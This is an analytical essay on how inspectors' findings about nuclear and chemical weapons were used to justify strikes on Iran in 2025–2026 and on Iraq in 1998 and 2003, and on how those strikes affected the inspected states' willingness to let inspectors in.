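# Weapons inspection findings as grounds for military attack, and their effect on cooperation with inspectors

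## How an inspection finding is made and what it permits

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in.

In a weapons inspection, an outside body checks whether a state is meeting an obligation not to build certain arms. The obligation usually comes from a treaty, such as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though the UN Security Council imposed one on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Several times, governments have cited inspectors' findings to explain why they bombed or invaded the inspected state, as with Iraq in 1998 and 2003. If states come to expect this, they have a reason to keep inspectors out. The strength of that reason depends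 partly on what a finding permits, and in public debate people often confuse the inspectors' report, the governments' vote on it and the legal right to use force.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. About 182 countries had safeguards agreements in 2024, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*. Inspectors visit plants, run monitoring equipment, take environmental samples that can reveal stray uranium particles, and study satellite images.

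Much of the work behind a finding is bookkeeping. Under Article 30 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the technical conclusion of that work is the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a period, with the limits of accuracy. For example, a plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 30 should hold 90. If inspectors measure 89.6, give or take half a kilogram, the gap is within the measurement error. If they measure 80, the gap needs an explanation, but the figure alone cannot show whether uranium went into a weapon or a waste drum, or whether a clerk made a mistake.

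The results go to the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, who reports to the Board. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors judge compliance themselves and must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report on. In practice this has changed. Findlay (2016) recounts in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that in 2003 the United States pressed the Agency's staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, because the word would send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran and did not want that. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, took legal advice, learned that he had discretion, and wrote of "breaches" instead. Staff did not use "non-compliance" in any later case up to the time of Findlay's article. In an inspection report, they therefore describe what inspectors saw, were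 told or could not establish, and leave others to judge compliance.

The Board's 35 members are governments, each with one vote. A noncompliance finding needs only a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count against it. In June 2025, MyJoyOnline reported, 19 governments voted for the finding, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. Findlay thinks political controversy is inevitable because governors with different interests and allegiances make the final judgment. But he also describes the Board as slow to condemn a fellow member and more inclined to ask for further verification. The accused state has little recourse. Under Article 22 of its agreement, Iran can take most disputes with the Agency to arbitration, but not a dispute over the Board's finding that the Agency cannot rule out diversion.

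A finding reaches the Security Council only if the Board reports it there, a step called referral. The wording of Article XII.C makes this a duty. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the article into numbered steps and notes that the Board can take the last three together or one after another. In practice, the Board has treated the timing and manner of referral as its own choice. Findlay notes that it reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", and that the Council understood that no action was expected and took none.

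In Iran's case, the Board delayed its report to the Security Council. Its resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off deciding when to report and what to include. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* confirms that referral required a separate resolution. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored it, called the duty to report mandatory in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), which also lists the meetings at which the Board had deferred the report. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, with 23 in favour, three against and eight abstaining. Israel and the United States had struck Iran in June 2025, while the matter was still before the Board, and a second war had begun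 on 28 February 2026.

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action on a referral. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2026, Russia and China opposed a new referral. The Council met on 27 October 2026 and heard Grossi ask for access, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because both countries hold vetoes.

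### "Cannot verify" and "has a weapon"

The IAEA's member states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. The closest thing to a test is Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows a model common to NPT states. Under it, the Board may report a state if it finds the Agency "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board can therefore act both when inspectors establish that material has been diverted and when they cannot tell. A government could fail this test because it has lost its records, even if it is not hiding a bomb.

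This standard is sensible because a demand for proof would have made the system useless. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds that the drafters who negotiated the system in the early 1970s doubted inspectors would ever prove diversion outright, since a state intent on it would be unlikely to leave a weapon where they could find it. But he argues that before the Board infers diversion from unexplained activity, the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. If a state refuses to cooperate at all, he thinks the refusal itself justifies a noncompliance finding, without any conclusion about diversion.

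A noncompliance finding is usually evidence of obstruction, sometimes of a kind that is hard to explain innocently, but it falls well short of evidence that a bomb exists. The 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium was a more direct reason for alarm. Grossi has said that Iran could build as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to, but according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), he added that this did not mean Iran had one.

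The test is awkward to apply after an attack, because the attack can itself make verification impossible. In June 2026 the Board repeated that the Agency could not rule out diversion, this time after a year without access to uranium that Iran had previously declared (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, rejected the later referral to the Security Council, saying that the American and Israeli attacks had produced the circumstances the Board called violations (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). He is partly right. Carlson allows that a serious safety problem may justify closing a site for a limited time, provided the state agrees with the Agency on another way to do the checks, and bomb damage seems to qualify. But it would not excuse the continued refusal to engage that the Agency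 reported in September 2026, and it does not affect the original finding, which came before the attacks.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, with two main exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action if it considers that measures short of force, such as sanctions, would be inadequate or have proved so. In practice, it authorizes willing states to take that action. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and must immediately report to the Council what it has done. This report, called an Article 51 letter, is often the best record of the legal justification an attacker claims.

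A vote by the Agency's Board fits neither exception. If a state fails to correct its noncompliance, the Board can curtail the Agency's assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership privileges, but none of these measures involves force. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of possible lessons from arms agreements for AI agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write that the Agency supplies information to the Security Council and to member states but cannot act directly. Referring a case to the Security Council does not itself authorise force; it only puts the matter before the body that could. In its resolutions on Iran of June 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, the Board also expressed support for a diplomatic solution.

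The IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit, has gone further and declared that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violate the Charter. Grossi reminded the Board of this on 13 June 2025, according to a later IAEA report on Iran (2026). Four days earlier, he had told the Board that unless Iran resolved the open questions, he could not give assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful. An attacker may argue that the words "devoted to peaceful purposes" exclude such a programme from protection, but it would still need a right to attack under Article 42 or Article 51.

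Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 51 covers an attack that has not yet happened. Those who read it strictly take the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally, and argue that any looser rule would let each government decide for itself which threats justify force. Defenders of anticipatory self-defence reply that the article calls the right "inherent", and so preserves an older customary right to strike first when an attack is imminent and no other means will stop it. They add that no government can reasonably wait for a nuclear weapon to land. Some would stretch "imminent" to cover the last good chance to stop a weapons programme, even if any attack lies years away. This is much harder to defend, and in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor, which Israel had justified on similar grounds.

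### Four ways an inspection can serve an attack

If a finding authorises nothing, it can still be useful to a government that wants to attack, and in more than one way.

The most ambitious use of a finding is as *legal ground*. The attacker claims that the violation itself, as recorded by inspectors or the Council, permits the use of force. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq had committed a "material breach" of the 1991 ceasefire terms, which revived an earlier Council permission to use force. This kind of claim depends on a Council resolution, which a Board finding cannot replace.

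More often an attacker uses inspection as evidence of a threat. It claims self-defence and uses the inspectors' figures to help show that the danger is real and near. Quantities of enriched uranium are more useful for this than a noncompliance finding, because the Agency's inability to verify something is little indication of when anyone might attack. The attacker may repeat what the inspectors wrote or change "unaccounted for" to "hidden", so its claims need checking against their report.

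A finding can also provide *political cover or timing*. It may reassure allies and voters, or set the date of an attack, without having influenced the decision to attack. Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* cites reports that Israel timed its June 2025 strikes to the Board's resolution and used it as a casus belli, or justification for war. The one-day gap between the resolution and the strikes fits that account, but it equally fits an operation scheduled months before, since an air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare. Dated orders, deployments and cabinet decisions are better evidence of the finding's role than the date of the resolution.

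Finally, inspection can be a *source of target information*, such as where the centrifuges are, how deep the hall lies and which door leads to it. This use needs no finding, so a state with a perfect record is as exposed as a violator. Iran's agreement with the IAEA offers some protection. Article 5 requires the Agency to keep what it learns confidential, and Article 8 lets Iran ask inspectors to examine sensitive designs inside the country so that the documents need not leave it. But Article 5 allows the Agency to give specific information to its Board, which includes the United States, as far as the Agency's work requires. In June 2025 the Board also decided to publish the Director General's reports on the disputed issues. Information could also get out through leaks or spying, outside these lawful channels. It is hard to prove that an attacker used information from inspections, because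 satellites and intelligence services can find a large nuclear plant without it, and the bombing of a site that inspectors had visited does not show who supplied the coordinates.

### The chill on cooperation

The chill on cooperation occurs when a state gives inspectors less access because it fears that others will use the inspectors' findings or data to attack it. This motive is hard to establish, since access often falls after an attack and could do so for several other reasons. The state may have something to hide, it may be punishing the inspectors for a hostile vote, or it may be withholding access as a bargaining chip. The site may also have been destroyed.

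Iranian officials have given more than one of these reasons. Reza Najafi, the ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed facilities was materially impossible. Later that month President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which sounds more like bargaining. By November, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) had linked the refusal to the danger of further attack. Press TV is Iranian state media, and a government hiding a bomb programme would have good reason to say the same, so the stated fear is only weak evidence of Iran's motive on its own.

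Behaviour is more informative. A state that fears attack should guard most closely whatever would help an attacker bomb it, such as the new location of moved material, and should relent if it gets a credible promise that nobody will attack. A state hiding a weapon would keep refusing after such a promise. One that is bargaining would trade access for something unrelated to its safety, such as sanctions relief. Private records of officials discussing the risk of attack before deciding on access would be even stronger evidence, but they tend to surface only decades later or after a regime has fallen.

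The comparison must also account for Iran's earlier failures to cooperate, which the Board dated from 2019. Only the further decline after June 2025 can count as evidence that the strikes that month reduced cooperation. Threats can also increase cooperation, because a government that expects an invasion may admit inspectors to avoid one. A loss of cooperation caused by strikes is hardest to detect in states that nobody has attacked. If a government watched the bombing of Iran and quietly decided against some future inspection agreement, there would be no drop in access to measure.

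## Iraq, December 1998: the Butler report and four days of bombing

The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, chaired UNSCOM in 1998. By then Iraq still had not accounted for its old weapons to UNSCOM's satisfaction, and it wanted an end to economic sanctions. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and the monitoring of known sites on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

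The United States and Britain prepared to bomb, but on 14 November, with American aircraft already in the air, Iraq promised full cooperation and President Bill Clinton called off the attack. Inspectors went back three days later. Washington and London warned that if Iraq broke its word they would strike without returning to the Security Council. The Council offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's disarmament, a possible step towards lifting sanctions, once UNSCOM and the IAEA had reported full cooperation. Butler therefore had to judge how well Iraq was cooperating rather than whether it had weapons, and a bad report was likely to bring an air attack.

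### Two reports on the same month

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent both reports to the Council on 15 December. The IAEA's was about a page long. In it, Mohamed ElBaradei listed 28 inspections of sites the Agency had inspected before, 11 inspections of new sites and 113 visits to collect environmental samples (Annan, *Lettre datée du 15 décembre 1998*). He wrote that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation" for this work (English wording from the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted; United States, United Kingdom Say Diplomacy Exhausted*, 1998).

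Butler (1998), in *The Iraq Crisis*, concluded that Iraq had not given UNSCOM the full cooperation it promised and had imposed new restrictions. His case was strongest on documents. UNSCOM had asked for twelve sets and received one, of 64 pages, which on a first reading did not contain what it wanted. Iraq also refused to hand over an air force record of the special munitions it used in the 1980s, which would have helped inspectors estimate how many chemical weapons should be left. However, Butler wrote that most monitoring inspections went ahead with Iraq's cooperation. The exceptions included a site that inspectors could not enter because it was a Friday, and a dispute over photographing bombs. Inspectors also made unannounced visits to undeclared sites and got into all but one, which belonged to an Iranian opposition group.

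The most serious dispute concerned six sites visited in December by a team looking for hidden weapons material. Iraq let the team into two without conditions. At a Ba'ath Party headquarters, where Butler said there was solid evidence of banned material, the team did not get satisfactory access despite long discussions. When the team got into a former security headquarters, it found no relevant material there. At the offices of Iraq's military-industrial corporation, the team judged that Iraq had expected the visit and prepared for it. The remaining site seemed to be a private home. By Butler's account, Iraq blocked one of the six inspections and defeated the purpose of two more. He then cancelled the rest of the team's programme.

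Butler gave no total for the month's inspections, so his report does not show what share of them Iraq obstructed. The total cited in the debate came from Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, who complained that Butler had singled out five incidents from 300 inspections, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *3955th Meeting* (1998). One of the five was the quarrel over the air force document, which was not an inspection. Iraq's table, which Annan forwarded in a separate letter (1998), also titled *Lettre datée du 15 décembre 1998*, lists 427 sites, but that figure includes the IAEA's work and 87 places where the Agency took samples.

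Even an agreed total would settle little, because a state with something to hide could open hundreds of harmless factories and close only the few buildings that mattered. But a government might also close a few buildings to protect its leader's security files, and Butler's evidence could not rule that out. Three days before the report, Reuters' *UNSCOM Inspectors Resume Full-Scale Operations in Iraq* noted that diplomats in Baghdad doubted that some of the incidents were major infringements. Annan told the Council that UNSCOM's report presented a mixed picture. He suggested three options, none involving force: no review for the time being, more time for Iraq to show its commitment, or a review regardless.

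### The order of events

The attack was under way before the Security Council could decide what to do. Broder and Crossette (1998) reported in *With Advance Word on U.N. Report, Clinton Set Strikes in Motion* that Butler had briefed American officials on his latest conclusions as early as Friday 11 December. In Jerusalem on Sunday the 13th, Clinton issued a secret order that started a 72-hour countdown. Butler delivered his report on Tuesday the 15th. Clinton, by then flying home, told his forces to be ready to strike within 24 hours, and confirmed the decision early on Wednesday.

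Overnight, American diplomats advised Butler to withdraw his staff. According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998), he did so and informed Annan rather than consulting him. The IAEA, which depended on UNSCOM for logistics, moved its staff to Bahrain. The Council began private consultations on Iraq at 11:44 a.m. on Wednesday in New York. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that night that Butler was there defending his conclusions when news of the first strikes came in.

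Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq* describes the order of the 13th as an order to attack on the 16th. Officials cited by Broder and Crossette put the final decision on the 15th, after the report had arrived. Clinton already knew on the 13th what Butler was going to write, so the difference matters less than it might seem. The military plans predated the report, and William Cohen, the defence secretary, said that his forces had been prepared to act at any time in December. But he also said they were waiting for the report, and Clinton had shown in November that he would stop an attack at the last minute if Iraq gave way, so a finding of full cooperation would probably have stopped this one too. Butler's conclusions seem to have influenced the decision, though the formal report came too late to do so.

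Such close contact raised the suspicion that Washington had helped to write the report. On 16 December *The Washington Post*, as quoted by Norm Dixon in the Australian weekly *Green Left*, cited sources who said that administration officials had played a direct part in shaping Butler's text. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned from UNSCOM in August, became the report's best-known critic, but his documented accusations at this time concerned American control of intelligence. Russian, Chinese and UN officials alleged instead that Butler had played down Iraq's offences in his meetings with Annan and on trips to Moscow and Paris, so that the harsh report came as a surprise.

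Butler denied all of it. He said the report "danced to no one's tune" and that he had always meant to deliver it on that Monday or Tuesday. The early briefings are well attested, but the claim about the wording rests on unnamed sources. Most of the incidents were hardly in dispute, since Hamdoon acknowledged the argument about Friday, the demand for a written request at the party headquarters and the refusal over the air force document. If American officials did influence the text, they more likely affected its emphasis and conclusion than its facts.

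### How Washington and London used it

Clinton (1998), in *Address to the Nation Announcing Military Strikes on Iraq*, said that Iraq had failed to cooperate in "four out of the five categories". Butler's report describes four areas of work, adds a complaint that Iraq had never passed a law against banned weapons activity, and gives no such count. To reach four failures in five, Clinton apparently had to count the missing law as a category and monitoring as a failure, although most monitoring inspections had gone ahead with Iraq's help. He also said that Iraq had "repeatedly blocked" inspections of suspect sites, but Butler had described one clear case and some partial ones. Clinton further charged that Iraq had ordered the destruction of documents before an inspection, a claim that is not in Butler's report.

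Clinton went furthest beyond Butler's report when he explained what its findings meant. Butler had written that UNSCOM could not carry out its substantive disarmament work, but Clinton told Americans that the inspectors were saying their work would be "a sham" even if they stayed. He named Iraq's nuclear programme among the targets and did not mention that the IAEA had reported adequate cooperation that week. Some of his reasons did not depend on the inspectors. He argued that American threats would lose credibility if Iraq escaped punishment, that delay would let Iraq disperse its forces, and that an attack during Ramadan, which began that weekend, would offend Muslims.

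In the Council, the two governments relied on the "material breach" argument rather than on self-defence. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, cited Resolution 1205, in which the Council had condemned Iraq's October ban as a flagrant violation, as establishing the breach that revived the 1990 authorisation of force. Iraq had withdrawn the ban in November, so he cited Butler's report as evidence that the violation was continuing. Lavrov replied that the Council had kept control of the matter in the same resolution. Sweden's ambassador, Hans Dahlgren, blamed Iraq for the crisis and said that his government might support force as a last resort, but only by a decision of the Council. His objection is hard to answer, because the Council had asked for the reports so that it could decide what to do next, and two of its members acted while the other thirteen were still discussing them.

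### UNSCOM and the choice of targets

The bombing, called Operation Desert Fox, lasted 70 hours and ended on 19 December. American and British forces hit 97 sites, according to *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005). Only eleven belonged to the weapons industry, nearly all of them connected with missiles. Another 32 were air defences, 47 were command centres, security units or Republican Guard bases, six were airfields and one was an oil refinery. Saddam Hussein's sleeping quarters were one of the principal targets on the first night, according to *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999). American officials said that the units guarding Saddam also hid his weapons, but Clinton had said in his address that the best way to end the threat was a new Iraqi government.

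UNSCOM had also turned to eavesdropping, because some of the people guarding Saddam were also hiding weapons. American officials confirmed the outline of the operation to *The Washington Post* in January 1999 (reposted by Klevnas as *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*). In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq and recorded the coded traffic of its security forces, which analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then decoded. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, had approved this as a way to learn how Iraq hid things. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that relayed the traffic to its National Security Agency. It gave Butler and his deputy what it considered relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam. Officials called the extra intelligence a bonus and said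 it had been of little use against the Iraqi government.

A second operation came to light in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a newspaper report that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried UNSCOM's camera pictures to Baghdad, and had used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The operation had no connection with UNSCOM's mandate, and UNSCOM did not know about it. Ekeus, Butler and Annan all denied any knowledge of it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but said that everything the United States did was in support of UNSCOM. The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the first because it depends on unnamed officials.

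UNSCOM's information very probably helped the bombers hit the weapons plants. Conversino writes that the planners benefited from years of this information, and that inspectors had recorded where in the plants Iraq kept the machines that would be hardest to replace under sanctions. Inspectors collected such records in their ordinary work, without any need for spying. It is less certain that the intercepts guided the strikes on Saddam's security forces. Press reports based on sources in Annan's office said that they had, but his spokesman replied that the office had only rumours about the American use of UNSCOM. The choice of targets fits the allegation, though the United States had other ways to locate palaces and barracks.

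### Four years without inspectors

Butler withdrew the inspectors in December 1998 for their safety. Many newspapers later wrote that Iraq had expelled them, an error that the media-watch group FAIR has pointed out. Iraq then refused to let them back. On 21 December, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said that "the moment America and Britain launched missiles against Iraq they killed UNSCOM" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment*, 1998). He would not discuss even limited monitoring until the Council lifted sanctions.

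UNSCOM never resumed its work. In March 1999, a UN panel advised that future inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring should serve only the Security Council's resolutions. In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia opposed any role for UNSCOM's people in the new commission and objected to Ekeus as its head, partly because Baghdad would not accept him. Iraq also kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002.

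The bombing caused the initial loss of access. On 15 December inspectors were working across Iraq, though they were obstructed at some important sites, and two days later none were left. The bombing's part in Iraq's refusal to readmit them for four years is harder to assess. Iraq had already stopped inspections twice that year, and had relented in November only under threat of attack. Aziz's demand for an end to sanctions looks more like bargaining than fear. After the 2003 invasion, former senior officials told American investigators that they had been satisfied with the outcome of Desert Fox, because they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them. The investigators found that Saddam had come to regard such air strikes as the worst he could expect. If so, the bombing kept inspectors out by making the consequences of refusal seem tolerable, rather than by making Iraq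 afraid to cooperate.

Iraq's fear of inspection data had some basis, though. In the letter that Annan forwarded before the attack, Iraq had protested that a missile team's monitoring equipment endangered Iraqi military communications, and that inspectors wanted to read the files of the Special Security Organization. These complaints are weak evidence on their own, but the disclosures of 1999 partly supported them. The disclosures also gave Iraq a respectable reason to refuse UNSCOM's return and made it harder for the Security Council to unite in demanding it.

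The strikes also left Iraq little reason to give way. During the bombing, Cohen said that nothing Iraq did could now stop it. Iraq's cooperation with the IAEA brought no protection either. The agency had reported getting the cooperation it needed, but it lost its access along with UNSCOM. Iraq's missile programme, the main weapons target of the bombing, sped up once the inspectors had gone.

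## Iraq, 2002–2003: the inspectors' reports and the invasion

Iraq had kept inspectors out since the bombing of December 1998. On 16 September 2002 it announced that it would readmit them without conditions, after appeals from Annan and Arab governments and while American leaders were talking openly of war. The Iraq Inquiry, Sir John Chilcot's official British investigation, which reported in 2016, found that Washington had turned its attention to regime change in Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the fall of the Taliban. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, offered partnership, hoping to keep the United States from acting alone. The United States therefore already wanted to remove Iraq's government when the inspectors returned, and their reports would affect how many other states supported Washington.

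### Resolution 1441 and what it left open

The UN Security Council set the terms of the inspectors' return on 8 November 2002, when it unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*. The Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, in particular by failing to cooperate with inspectors. The resolution stated the breach explicitly, whereas in 1998 Britain had had to argue for one from looser wording. The resolution's next paragraph, however, gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Inspectors could enter any building at once, including the presidential sites that had been under special rules since early 1998, and could interview anyone in private, outside Iraq if the inspectors chose.

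Under paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to comply and cooperate fully, would be a further material breach and would be reported to the Security Council "for assessment". Paragraph 11 required the two chief inspectors to report immediately any interference or failure to comply. The Council would then meet to "consider the situation". In the resolution, the Council also reminded Iraq of its repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

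The Council deliberately left open who would decide that Iraq had committed a further breach, and whether states could then use force without another vote. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, discussed this by telephone on 12 November with Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, who advised the government on law. Straw said that France and Russia had insisted that the Council discuss any breach before military action, but had accepted a text that did not specify whether it had to adopt a second resolution. Goldsmith thought at that stage that only the Council could decide whether there was a serious breach.

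The ambiguity allowed all fifteen members to vote in favour, but it left the inspectors in a difficult position because nobody had settled how bad a report had to be before it led to war. UN News (2002) reported that Singapore's representative told the Council that the success or failure of inspections could make the difference between peace and war.

### Three statements by Blix and one by ElBaradei

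Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA until 1997, chaired UNMOVIC. Its inspections began on 27 November. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January that there were two kinds of cooperation. Cooperation on process meant opening doors and letting aircraft fly. Cooperation on substance meant handing over banned weapons or giving convincing evidence that none remained. He used the same distinction in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, and on 7 March he brought his account up to date in the *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003). His picture of Iraq changed over those six weeks:

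| | 27 January | 14 February | 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sites | Open everywhere, and prompt with one exception | Still without problems | Few difficulties, far fewer than UNSCOM had |
| Weapons | Some empty chemical warheads | A few empty chemical munitions; Al Samoud 2 missile over the range limit | No mobile or underground weapons plants found; 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles destroyed |
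| Evidence from Iraq | A 12,000-page declaration with nothing new on the open questions | Papers without new evidence, but possibly "a more active attitude" | More initiatives since late January; unclear how many questions they would settle |
| Private interviews | 11 people asked, none accepted | Three accepted | 38 asked, 10 accepted |

The January statement was the harshest. Blix said that Iraq seemed not to have come to "a genuine acceptance – not even today" of disarmament. Iraq's declaration left out a table listing imports of some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The omission looked deliberate because the pages had been renumbered. Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and had imported 380 rocket engines in violation of sanctions. Inspectors had also found some 3,000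 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers. But Blix added that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

By 14 February, UNMOVIC had screened three-quarters of its more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. On 5 February, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had shown the Council satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as a sign that Iraq was clearing out chemical weapons before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

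Iraq's cooperation improved late. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report* (2003), finished at the end of February, still described the disarmament results as "very limited so far". A week later Blix told the Council that Iraq was destroying its missiles, and that "we are not watching the breaking of toothpicks". He said that Iraq's recent steps could be seen as active, "or even 'proactive'", but that after three or four months they were not "immediate", as Resolution 1441 required. Settling the main remaining questions would take months, even if Iraq helped.

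ElBaradei's report the same day was more favourable to Iraq. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme", according to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting. The American case rested partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq had given the Agency design papers, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, and the Agency's experts concluded from these that the tubes were very probably for rockets. They also found that documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. ElBaradei could be firmer than Blix partly because a stock of anthrax could fit in a cellar, while a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and leaves traces that inspectors can sample.

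### What Washington and London quoted

Blair reported to Parliament on 3 February, a week after Blix's first statement. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* records that he cited Blix's remark about genuine acceptance and his warning that the chemical warheads could be the "tip of an iceberg". Blair concluded that the situation "could not be clearer". Before giving the iceberg warning, Blix had said of Iraq's claim to have overlooked the warheads since 1991, "This could be the case". The Inquiry's summary of Blair's statement mentions neither this possibility nor the fact that Iraq had let inspectors into every site.

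On 7 March, Powell told the Council that he still found "a catalogue of non-cooperation". He said he knew that Iraq had underground facilities, although Blix had just reported that inspectors using ground-penetrating radar had so far found no underground weapons plants. Answering ElBaradei, Powell recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days from clearing Iraq when a large secret programme came to light. This was a fair warning about the Agency's record, but it did not rebut the new findings. He disputed the finding about the tubes, but the UN's summary of his speech contains no reply on the Niger documents.

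Powell also argued that if Iraq had truly decided to disarm, it would cooperate enthusiastically, without being coerced. In the same speech he credited the large American force near Iraq with what progress there was. By this reasoning, no concession Iraq made under threat could count in its favour, and it was under threat the whole time. Blix had already applied the same standard when he held up South Africa, which chose to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors, as the example Iraq had failed to follow.

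Iraq misused the reports too. Its representative told the Council that the inspectors had proved there were no banned weapons, although Blix had said in February that many weapons were still unaccounted for and that their existence was "not excluded".

### How "unaccounted for" became "possession"

Iraq gave UNMOVIC the air force record of bombs used against Iran that it had withheld from UNSCOM in 1998, and Blix told the Council in January that he was encouraged. But the record contradicted what Iraq had declared earlier. Iraq had claimed to have used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, and the record showed that its air force had dropped only 13,000. That left

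19,500 − 13,000 = 6,500 bombs.

Blix estimated that the bombs contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which is roughly 150 kilograms a bomb. In the absence of evidence to the contrary, he said, "we must assume that these quantities are now unaccounted for".

The figure of 6,500 was the difference between two Iraqi statements about events at least fourteen years earlier, not a count by inspectors. Iraq might have kept the bombs or destroyed them without keeping proof, the record might have missed some air bases or some months, or the earlier declaration might have been a bad estimate. Blix evidently saw how people might use the number, because on 14 February he returned to the 1,000 tonnes and said, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

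On 3 February, Blair told Parliament about "thousands of missing munitions" and tons of agents "unaccounted for". When he asked the House of Commons to approve the war on 18 March, he listed up to 6,500 chemical munitions among the items inspectors could not account for when they left in 1998. He dismissed as "palpably absurd" the claim that Saddam had since decided to destroy such weapons himself. Blair used the inspectors' term but rejected the innocent explanation they had left open, so his listeners could only conclude that the munitions still existed.

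Blair's inference was reasonable enough to persuade many people who opposed the war. Iraq had lied repeatedly, and a government that had destroyed its weapons would normally want to prove it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who has studied the Iraqi side, notes that governments across Europe and the Middle East believed that Iraq might have weapons or programmes to make them. They based this belief on Iraq's past conduct and on intelligence. The inspectors had not established it, but Blair's use of their numbers made it look as though they had.

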